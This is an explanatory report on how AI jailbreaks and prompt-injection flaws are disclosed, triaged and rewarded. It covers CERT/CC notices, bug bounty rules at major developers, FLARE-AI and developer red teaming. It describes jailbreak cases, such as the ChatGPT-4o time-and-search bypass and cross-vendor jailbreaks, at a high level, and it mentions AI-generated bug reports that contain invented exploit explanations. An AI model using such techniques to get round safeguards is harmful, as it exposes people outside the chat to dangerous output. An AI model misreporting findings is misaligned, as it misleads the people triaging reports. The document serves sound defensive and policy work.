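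Anthropic, which uses Claude to find bugs in other people's software, made a bigger cut three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Like Silvanovich, Anthropic argues that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. After a patch, Anthropic will still withhold full technical details for 30 days, down from 45, whereas Project Zero has dropped such delays.

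These deadlines cover bugs that Project Zero and Anthropic find in software, not jailbreaks that outsiders find in Claude. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves reports made to Anthropic to a separate policy. Some of the reasoning still applies to chatbots, because if two automated searches can find the same bug, they can presumably find the same jailbreak, which makes keeping it secret for long risky. The point about reading patches applies less well, because developers change hosted chatbots on their own servers, where attackers can't inspect the new version.

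### CERT/CC and the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak

In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak that made OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o give instructions on forbidden subjects such as weapons and malware. He had trouble finding anyone to take the report. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, the company that handles its security reports, and US authorities including the FBI showed no interest. SC Media reported that he then turned to CERT/CC and its online coordination system, VINCE.

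CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on schedule 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). ChatGPT removed the tester's message and displayed a notice that it broke the rules, but then answered it. Presumably one safeguard had flagged the request as forbidden while another part of the system continued to process it, which is useful for engineers to know.

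In its published notice, VU#733789, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quoted a spokesperson thanking the finder. But the same notice lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement from the company. The machine-readable edition, which CERT/CC reissued in July 2026, contains no CVE identifier or severity score and lists no affected products.

These gaps are partly clerical, but they also reflect the difference between an installed program and a hosted model. An ordinary notice is useful mainly because it tells people which version to install. ChatGPT users had nothing to install and no version number to check. CERT/CC still helped by independently reproducing the flaw, setting a deadline, and providing a way to reach a company that had sent the finder elsewhere, even though its form wasn't designed for this kind of case.

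### Where each step goes wrong

Kuszmar's difficulty in making the initial report was not unusual. In their paper on FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI flaw researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on social media.

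Triage is harder because the recipient needs to know which system the finder was using. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. The user's location can matter too, because local laws differ. Most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Even with full details, an engineer who tries to reproduce the problem and gets three refusals can't interpret them without knowing how often the finder succeeded.

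The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is poorly suited to ranking these reports because it measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that produces only forbidden text may not damage any of them, so on a strict reading it would score zero, even if the text helped someone make a weapon. Developers have had to devise other scales for jailbreaks.

The next step is the fix, where the process designed for software fits generative AI worst. A patch for the backup program removes the flaw, and anyone can check that the new version blocks the old attack. Longpre and colleagues point out that an AI model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Retraining might cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 3%, and whether that counts as fixed depends on how many tries an attacker gets.

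Checking a fix also takes many tries. If a finder repeats the attack ten times after the supposed fix and gets ten refusals, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). A hundred refusals in a row would lower the limit to about 3%.

A developer can change a hosted model or its filters at any time without telling anyone. If a jailbreak that worked on Monday fails on Thursday, the cause may be a fix prompted by the report, an unrelated update, or chance. The finder can't go back to the old version to prove that the jailbreak worked, so finders need to save transcripts with dates and times.

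One advantage of hosting is that a change to ChatGPT's servers can reach all its users at once. When a vendor patches ordinary software, many users take weeks to install the patch, and attackers can exploit them in the meantime. If people download a model and run it themselves, the developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw the copies already in circulation.

All this makes it difficult to agree on a publication date. In the classic arrangement, the finder publishes once the vendor has fixed the flaw, so both sides need to know when that has happened. Project Zero has long struggled with this for code that vendors run on their own servers. Silvanovich says the team often has to contact a vendor several times about one bug before they agree on whether it is fixed. Project Zero's new policy avoids the argument by basing the deadline only on the number of days since the report.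 Jailbreak finders could sensibly do the same, provided they limit what they publish if the jailbreak still works at the deadline.

### One technique, several companies

A transferable flaw is one that appears in several companies' systems. In ordinary software, this usually happens because the companies share code or follow the same faulty standard. Different companies train their language models on different data, yet the same jailbreak often works on many of these models.

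CERT/CC handled two such jailbreaks in spring 2025. The first, another of Kuszmar's findings, worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The second, from Jacob Liddle, worked on seven of the eight. Attackers could use almost identical wording on each service, according to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought that their reach increased the risk.

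The companies got different amounts of warning. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first group had 50 days and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot appears among the affected services, but the notice has no entry showing whether or when CERT/CC told Microsoft.

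CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had responded and changed their services, but only DeepSeek has a statement in the vendor-by-vendor listing. DeepSeek said that the model had made up the supposedly leaked internal settings in the finder's example, and that the finding was therefore a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It disputed that CERT/CC should list this sort of finding, but didn't deny that someone could get round its safeguards. CERT/CC then listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice names DeepSeek as a service on which it worked.

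With a transferable flaw, no publication date suits everyone. Publishing when the first company has a fix leaves the others' products exposed, while waiting for the slowest company lets attackers who already know the technique keep using it. The finder may not know which products run on an affected model. When Anthropic finds a widespread pattern of bugs in other people's software, its policy is to notify everyone affected, and give them the support they need to respond, before going public. That is a reasonable aim for a company with Anthropic's resources, but a lone researcher would struggle to do it.

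Developers could take over some of the work of reporting flaws by warning each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, even when their models plausibly share the flaw, and suggest that competition discourages it. If a finder reports a flaw to only one company, other developers may therefore not learn of it.

### How much to publish

Finders can publish part of what they found, deciding separately whether to reveal the product, the technique, the exact prompts, the outputs and the success rate.

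A finder who publishes a jailbreak in full lets other people check the claim, which matters because jailbreaks often fail when somebody else tries them. But publication also lets readers use the jailbreak. Many are written in ordinary English, so anyone who can read the prompt can use it. Turning a description of a software bug into a working attack used to take more skill, although language models are changing that. An old jailbreak may also still work on another company's model or after a little rewording, whereas an old software exploit stops working on patched machines. Even CERT/CC's notice on ChatGPT-4o, published after OpenAI's mitigation, explained the method clearly enough for a reader without technical training to try variations.

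A redacted account leaves out the most usable parts. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, publishes a short description of each case and sells the rest. In *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak*, anyone can read the type of attack and that it affected several models, while customers also get the full prompts, their variants and signatures for detecting the attack. Defenders who pay get the details, but academics and small developers may not be able to afford them, and the free summary already gives a skilled attacker some idea of where to look. Haize Labs redacted its 2024 list differently, leaving out model names and success rates.

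A finder can also publish the results without the technique, naming only the product, the kind of forbidden behaviour and the success rate. That may be all a company choosing a chatbot needs. But readers then have to trust the finder, who may be selling something. An independent body can help by reproducing the result privately and vouching for it, as CERT/CC did for Kuszmar.

Finders can reveal even less, as in a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team began telling the public the vendor, the product and the relevant dates, but no technical details. The team wanted to shorten the time between the first report and users installing the fix. A similar announcement about a chatbot would tell people very little unless it included a success rate or the kind of harm involved, because people already assume that ChatGPT has some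 undiscovered jailbreak.

Sometimes a finder should publish nothing. If a technique reliably gets several models to give instructions for biological weapons and no developer has fixed it, there is a strong case for telling only the developers and perhaps a government body. With sexual images of children, possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime, even when a model generated the image and the recipient is the developer's safety team. Few reporting systems warn finders about this, according to Longpre and colleagues.

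What to disclose, and to whom, should depend mostly on what the reader could do with each detail. The developer needs the exact prompts and should get them privately. Other developers need at least the technique, so they can test their own models. Customers need to know what the product fails at and how often. Very few members of the public need the prompts, and most of those who do are researchers, who could ask for them.

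### The case for treating AI flaws like any other

Many security professionals doubt that AI needs its own disclosure process. Tenable, for example, found flaws in ChatGPT that could expose private data. Users whose data leaks have no reason to care whether a prompt injection or a badly configured database caused it. Either way, the company has to be told, the leak has to be stopped, and users should eventually find out, and the existing process handles all three.

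People have been making this argument since well before ChatGPT. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), slides from CERT/CC's parent institute, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper published by Stanford University, recommended applying the established policies to AI, partly because too many organisations were adopting the technology without knowing it could be attacked. In 2024, Allen Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC described what they had learned from coordinating machine-learning cases, work that Longpre and colleagues describe as extending the existing frameworks to AI.

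Most of the difficulties also have older counterparts. Some ordinary bugs appear only once in a thousand runs because they depend on the precise timing of two parts of a program. Web companies were changing hosted software without notice long before chatbots existed. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws made public in 2018, affected chips from several manufacturers and were very hard to fix. Project Zero made an exception to its deadline for them. Security researchers handled each of these problems without setting up a separate system.

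A new process for AI would also need staff, rules, a reputation and the trust of vendors, which took CERT/CC decades to acquire. Finders would have to decide whether a flaw was an "AI flaw" before they knew where to report it. Check Point's bypass of Lockdown Mode, for example, was an ordinary bug in an AI product, so it could have gone to either the new process or the existing one.

I have few objections to this argument when it is applied to security flaws. Most of the people proposing reforms also have few, and they borrow heavily from the old process.

 

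Coordinated disclosure fits content flaws badly because what counts as a flaw depends on the developer's policy. One company may allow its chatbot to explain how a particular poison works, while another forbids it. A finder has to show which rule the model broke and how often, but older vulnerability report forms have no place for either.

### Proposals for a better process

In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed an adaptation called coordinated flaw disclosure. It keeps the private report and the cooperation with the vendor, but covers flaws of any kind, not only security vulnerabilities.

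Participants in a red-teaming event at DEF CON tried it that year. Longpre and colleagues recount that each participant received a detailed model card, a document setting out what the model was for and what was in scope. Participants had to submit statistically valid reports, so a single strange answer was not enough. An independent panel settled disputes between participants and the vendor.

The model card and the panel address the problem that DeepSeek's reply raised. When the developer has written down what the model should do, a finder can show that it does something else, and if the two sides still disagree, the vendor doesn't decide alone. Longpre and colleagues conclude from the trial that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. However, Ghosh worked on both papers, and an organised event with a cooperative vendor is an easier test than reporting a flaw to a company that never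 asked for the report and has published only vague rules.

A broader plan came from 34 authors in 2025. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for three measures:

1. Finders should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement.
2. Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
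3. The industry should build shared infrastructure to get each report to everyone it affects.

The standard report would include the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For the third measure, Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to model developers, app makers, hosting sites and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. It would also set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Someone who found a flaw alone would no longer have to track down eight companies. But the center would need the companies' cooperation, and it would have to protect a collection of unfixed jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

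The authors included people from Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but no one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic advised on the next project, FLARE-AI.

### FLARE-AI

For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. Only three let a finder stay anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, had seven fields, and the longest, from the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

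The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in summer 2025. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing people only the questions relevant to their case. If a flaw involves sexual images of children, the form directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.

At the end, the finder gets a report in a standard format that software can read. The finder can just download it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and send it to all of them at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, so it avoids building up the collection of unfixed flaws that a coordination center might hold, which could tempt attackers. But no one at FLARE-AI checks the report or negotiates a disclosure date, so someone else has to coordinate.

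CERT/CC can now do some of it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the system that handled Kuszmar's report. CERT/CC and a specialist AI team at the same institute review incoming reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis there and advised the project, says they can issue CVE identifiers and public notices for AI flaws. She wants AI researchers to learn from the security field and to change it where necessary.

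FLARE-AI is at an early stage of adoption. The website works, the code is open source, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. But developers do not have to act on the reports they receive, and the form does not produce the filings that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported, or triaged faster, than the forms it is meant to connect.

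## What do bug bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

AI companies that run bug bounties mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker reach another person's data or act in that person's name. Few pay for jailbreaks. The main exceptions are private programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous biological information out of a model. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement before joining.

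### A survey of 264 AI companies

The widest survey of these rules comes from the University of Edinburgh. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI, chosen from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. The sample therefore includes the big model developers, makers of AI apps and suppliers of machine-learning tools, but not businesses such as shops that have only added a chatbot to their website.

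The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy in the security files that some websites publish, on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through search engines. They found 168 policies, some of them little more than an email address, and divided each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers labelled 422 passages from those companies' policies by theme. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 passages separately. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and the first author then labelled the rest.

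Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and the remaining 8% listed only a contact. AI risks were mentioned by 18% overall and by 48% of model developers.

The policies that did mention AI covered some types of flaw far more often than others. The table shows how often they put each type in or out of scope.

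| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept flaws they define by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's files, but they are much less consistent about flaws defined by a technique or a kind of output. The sample is small, so if just two more companies put jailbreaks in scope, the share that do would rise from 27% to 45%.

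Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 *proactive* because they address AI flaws and give people some way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, publish detailed guidance. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, only add AI products or attack types to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. A further 115 are *silent*, meaning they take reports but have not updated their rules to cover AI. The other 103 are *restrictive*.

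"Restrictive" is a harsh word for most of those 103 companies, since only seven explicitly refuse AI reports and the other 96 have no reporting channel at all. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy, yet it has patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through the assistant.

The researchers also looked at 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired leak.

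### The rules at four developers

The Edinburgh data end in August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their rules since. Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme that October, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. OpenAI had already raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that doesn't count as a security vulnerability. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

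On 7 May 2026 Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme and directed people who find security flaws to a public bounty. Microsoft has paid for flaws in its Copilot assistant since 2023. It last revised the Copilot rules (*Copilot Bounty Program*) in October 2026 and its general bounty terms (*Bounty Program Guidelines*) on 20 November. The private programmes for universal jailbreaks have separate rules. OpenAI (2026) updated its rules in July, and Anthropic set out its own in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

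| Programme and date of rules | Pays for | Leaves out | Top reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI (October 2025) | Changes to a victim's account or data, data theft, copying a model's parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, prompt injections as such | $20,000 | After reasonable notice and time for a fix |
| OpenAI security (2024, reward raised 2025) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's services | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, other content | $100,000 | When OpenAI authorises it, ideally within 90 days |
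| OpenAI safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, content violations without demonstrated harm | $7,500 | As for OpenAI security |
| OpenAI biology, private (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards | Everything else | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic security (May 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No maximum in the rules | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
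| Anthropic model safety, private (spring 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary security flaws | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Microsoft Copilot (autumn 2026) | Flaws with a demonstrated security impact | Content, leaked system prompts, injections that affect only the attacker | $30,000 | Outline after the fix, exploit details 30 days later |

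Google's exclusion of prompt injection probably covers only injections that change what the model writes and have no further effect on anyone. The company's top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data, and planting text in an email, a form of prompt injection, is one way to carry out such an attack.

In its severity guide for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or act as that user, without the victim clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft's Copilot bounty puts prompt injection in a category that pays at most $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection. A report that qualifies in several categories earns the highest award among them, so a prompt injection that leaks private information might earn $12,000. An incomplete report earns a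 tenth of the full amount.

When planted text hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI also requires the finder to reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. This saves triage staff from repeating an attack for hours, but it excludes injections that work less often and could still hijack many agents. OpenAI does allow case-by-case rewards for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

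A flaw can also go unrewarded when one company's product uses another's model. Copilot runs partly on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft tells people to report vulnerabilities in those models to OpenAI, whose public bounties don't pay for jailbreaks. For ordinary software, by contrast, Microsoft now pays for serious flaws in third-party code if they affect its online services and no other bounty covers them, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*.

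A hunter can also find a real flaw and earn nothing because the company is already working on others like it. Microsoft excludes patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations, but does not list them. In its May rules, Anthropic did warn that it was preparing a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code, and would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

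### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

In December 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the company's bug bounties: they usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and there may be infinitely many of them.

The point about sessions suits a case like the DPD poem, where the person who provoked the chatbot was the only one exposed to it until he shared the result. It works badly when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. If a chatbot helps a user plan an attack, the victims may never have opened the product, so a measure of harm to its users will miss them. Microsoft has a partial alternative for content problems, which considers the depth of the model's answer and whether the information is available elsewhere, but Microsoft doesn't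 yet give such problems severity ratings. Google (2023) used a similar test in its original rules, which excluded harmful answers that were already online.

Duplicates are a more serious obstacle. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, so it needs to know whether a second report describes the same one. With jailbreaks, that is often impossible to tell until the developer has retrained the model. A company that guesses wrong either pays twice for the same bug or denies a reward to someone who found a new one. This problem comes from the first-reporter rule, which is only one way to pay for jailbreaks. Gray Swan's contests, for example, divide a fixed pot of prize money.

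Companies have good reason not to buy jailbreaks one prompt at a time, because the supply is endless. If hunters can reword a blocked prompt and sell it again, the company will spend a lot without making the model noticeably safer. OpenAI made much the same argument in its 2024 bounty rules, where it said model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Software bugs haven't run out either, but companies have paid for them for decades because each repair leaves attackers with one fewer way in. A jailbreak repair has a comparable benefit only if it blocks more than one wording, which favours paying for general techniques over single prompts.

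Piao and colleagues respond to Google and OpenAI in two ways. They first describe a view that supports the exclusion, which is that the companies' existing rules already cover AI flaws that break security, and that the change is in people now expecting a product to prevent harm. They point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting abusive text. The comparison isn't very good, since a spell-checker doesn't give the writer knowledge they lacked.

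Their other, sharper response is that if abuse risks are inherent to the product and can't be fixed directly, these companies are knowingly selling something they can't repair. They liken this to the early software industry, whose approach the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They also credit Anthropic with the more hopeful view that safeguards improve with attention, and see its bounty as a product of that view. Even so, they don't ask companies to pay for reports of content flaws. They recommend that companies create a dedicated channel for reporting them, track the trends, and share data with outside researchers.

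In 2024 Google seemed open to reconsidering the exclusion. Brown and Jaycox summarised bug hunters' feedback as "do more" and planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks. The October 2025 programme still kept the exclusion. Google argued that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems and asked people to report them through the feedback tools inside its products, where a report can include the model and the context.

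A feedback button would help with a practical problem that Brown and Jaycox described. Even with a clear video of a chatbot misbehaving, Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour. They couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred tries. But people who report problems through a feedback button aren't paid, and those who spend weeks looking for jailbreaks may want payment.

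### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI get round most of Google's objections by buying very few kinds of jailbreak.

Anthropic gives people accepted into its private programme free access to its most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the public version, and a set of harmful questions about biology. They look for a technique that gets detailed answers to a wide range of such questions. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. The maximum was $15,000 when Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024. It rose to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and was $35,000 by spring 2026. Anthropic later opened a separate reporting programme for its model Claude Fable 5.

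OpenAI started with a stricter test in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which asked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The first person to do this would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. From the end of that month, only GPT-5.6 was in scope, with later models to follow.

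The fixed list of questions makes these programmes workable. Staff can test a submitted technique against the list and see whether it succeeds, without debating what counts as harmful. Requiring one technique to work on all the questions reduces the number of submissions, and so the number of possible duplicates. It is also obvious that instructions for a biological weapon endanger people outside the chat.

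The rising rewards may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, so companies must offer more to attract skilled people, or that companies worry more about jailbreaks as models improve. A company could help settle the question by publishing how many valid jailbreaks it had bought and how many hours the hunters had spent.

The narrow scope also means that a technique for reliably getting a model to help with fraud or encourage self-harm earns no bounty from either programme. OpenAI says it occasionally runs private campaigns on "certain harm types", but both examples it gives are about biology. People can report other problems to Anthropic by email and to OpenAI through a form.

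### What payment buys

A company that pays for a flaw gets the report and, usually, some control over when the finder can talk about it, though how much control varies a lot.

Google asks the least of finders, who must give reasonable notice and allow time for a fix before publishing if they want a reward. Brown and Jaycox wrote, "we buy bugs, not silence", and beyond those conditions Google doesn't try to control which flaws people disclose or how.

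OpenAI's 2024 security rules require people who find flaws to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises disclosure, which the team aims to do within 90 days of the report. SecurityWeek reports that the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules, with several additions. Anthropic endorses researchers' right to publish in its public bounty rules, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who follows them could wait indefinitely.

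Microsoft has stricter disclosure rules. A finder must stay silent about a flaw until Microsoft has fixed it. The finder can then describe it at a high level, but must withhold working exploit code and other details useful to attackers for another 30 days. Microsoft sometimes pays before it has released the fix, but the finder must still follow these rules after being paid. Anyone who breaks them may have to return the money.

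Microsoft also withdraws the bounty if the finder sets a deadline for the fix at any stage. Someone who reported a Copilot flaw on Project Zero's terms, with publication a fixed number of days later, would earn nothing. Microsoft understandably wants to test a fix properly rather than rush it. But finders who want the bounty have to give up the pressure of a deadline, and Microsoft alone decides how much to pay them.

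The private jailbreak programmes restrict disclosure the most. OpenAI's 2025 non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's participants can reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak they found, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or the questions, classifiers, models under test or other participants. Anthropic may use and publish anything they submit, indefinitely.

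Developers have good reason to keep the questions and techniques secret, because the successful answers could help someone make a weapon. The case for hiding the results is much weaker, since the number of universal jailbreaks that hunters found in a year would be very useful to anyone trying to judge the safeguards and would do little to help an attacker. The public learns that number only if the developer chooses to release it.

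### How much the companies have paid

Bounties for AI flaws began small. Google started offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year or so, it received over 140 reports and paid a little over $50,000 for them in total. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Brown and Jaycox described as similar to the rate across Google's bounties generally.

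The figures for 2025 are much higher, but press accounts disagree on how much Google paid through the programme that opened in October. heise online's *Google* reports that Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities that year, $390,000 of it through that programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the entire $890,000 to the programme.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives no annual total for AI, but it records more than $400,000 in rewards from an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April, six months before the new programme opened. That makes heise's division the more plausible one. If the $890,000 includes the Tokyo rewards, as it presumably does, nearly half of Google's AI rewards for the year came from that event. AI accounted for about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid for flaws of all kinds.

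Microsoft also spends heavily on events. Microsoft (2025) reported awarding over $1.6 million through a contest on Copilot and its cloud services, which drew more than 600 submissions. In early 2026 it ran a month-long bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Word, Outlook and its other office software, but only invited participants in that year's contest could claim the rewards.

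### Machine-written reports

All these programmes need people to read the reports, and in 2026 language models began producing reports faster than people could read them. The clearest example is Google's bounty programme for its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. According to heise, this programme was easily manageable in 2025, when it received 192 reports and rewarded 62 of them.

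By March 2026, Google was describing a "massive surge" of AI-generated bug reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug. Others identified real mistakes in code that an attacker could never reach. Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws, but the reports kept coming.

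On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in these open-source products through the programme. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain and has promised an update in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty also paused submissions, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (ThaiCERT, 2026).

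Other companies have responded by making finders do more of the checking. Anthropic's public bounty requires a working demonstration with each report, and Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports written by AI without further consideration. Microsoft's November terms make finders responsible for the accuracy of anything an AI tool helped them write. Microsoft can remove someone from the programme for submitting large numbers of reports that no human has validated.

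Even if better checking removed the invented bugs, the real ones would still create extra work. Google's AI agent PageBreak has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web apps. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, said publicly that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by the vulnerabilities that AI models were finding inside and outside the company, and that this was affecting how it handled Android fixes.

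So far, the flood of reports has mainly affected bounties for ordinary software. A public bounty for everyday jailbreaks would probably fare worse. Google's engineers can reject a report of a bug that doesn't exist, but if hunters submitted thousands of automated variations on one jailbreak, most might work, and someone would have to decide whom to pay.

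## How does outside testing differ from what developers do themselves?

Large developers attack their own products before releasing them, and often invite outsiders to help. Staff and invited testers start earlier than an uninvited firm and see much more of the system, but the developer largely decides what they look for and which findings become public.

### How developers test

Testers first choose which risks to test for. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the damage a product could do and working back to the attacks that might cause it. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' medical records than when it helps someone write stories. A small model that knows little chemistry may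 not need a chemical weapons test.

The Microsoft team also poses as ordinary users who aren't trying to break anything. In one test, it asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and recorded by hand who appeared in the images. In another test, team members posed as chatbot users in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it goes to an innocent user than when it goes to someone who tried to get it.

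Next, the developer decides which version of the model testers will attack. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training and also keep "helpful-only" versions with no safeguards. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-offs in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testing an early version without safeguards shows staff what the model might do if misused while they can still change its training. But that version is harder to use than the finished model and behaves differently, so some findings will be out of date by launch.

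People often explore first, and software then generates more examples of the problems they find. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 found several gaps, including ways to get sexual images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and built tests that staff could rerun cheaply on later versions.

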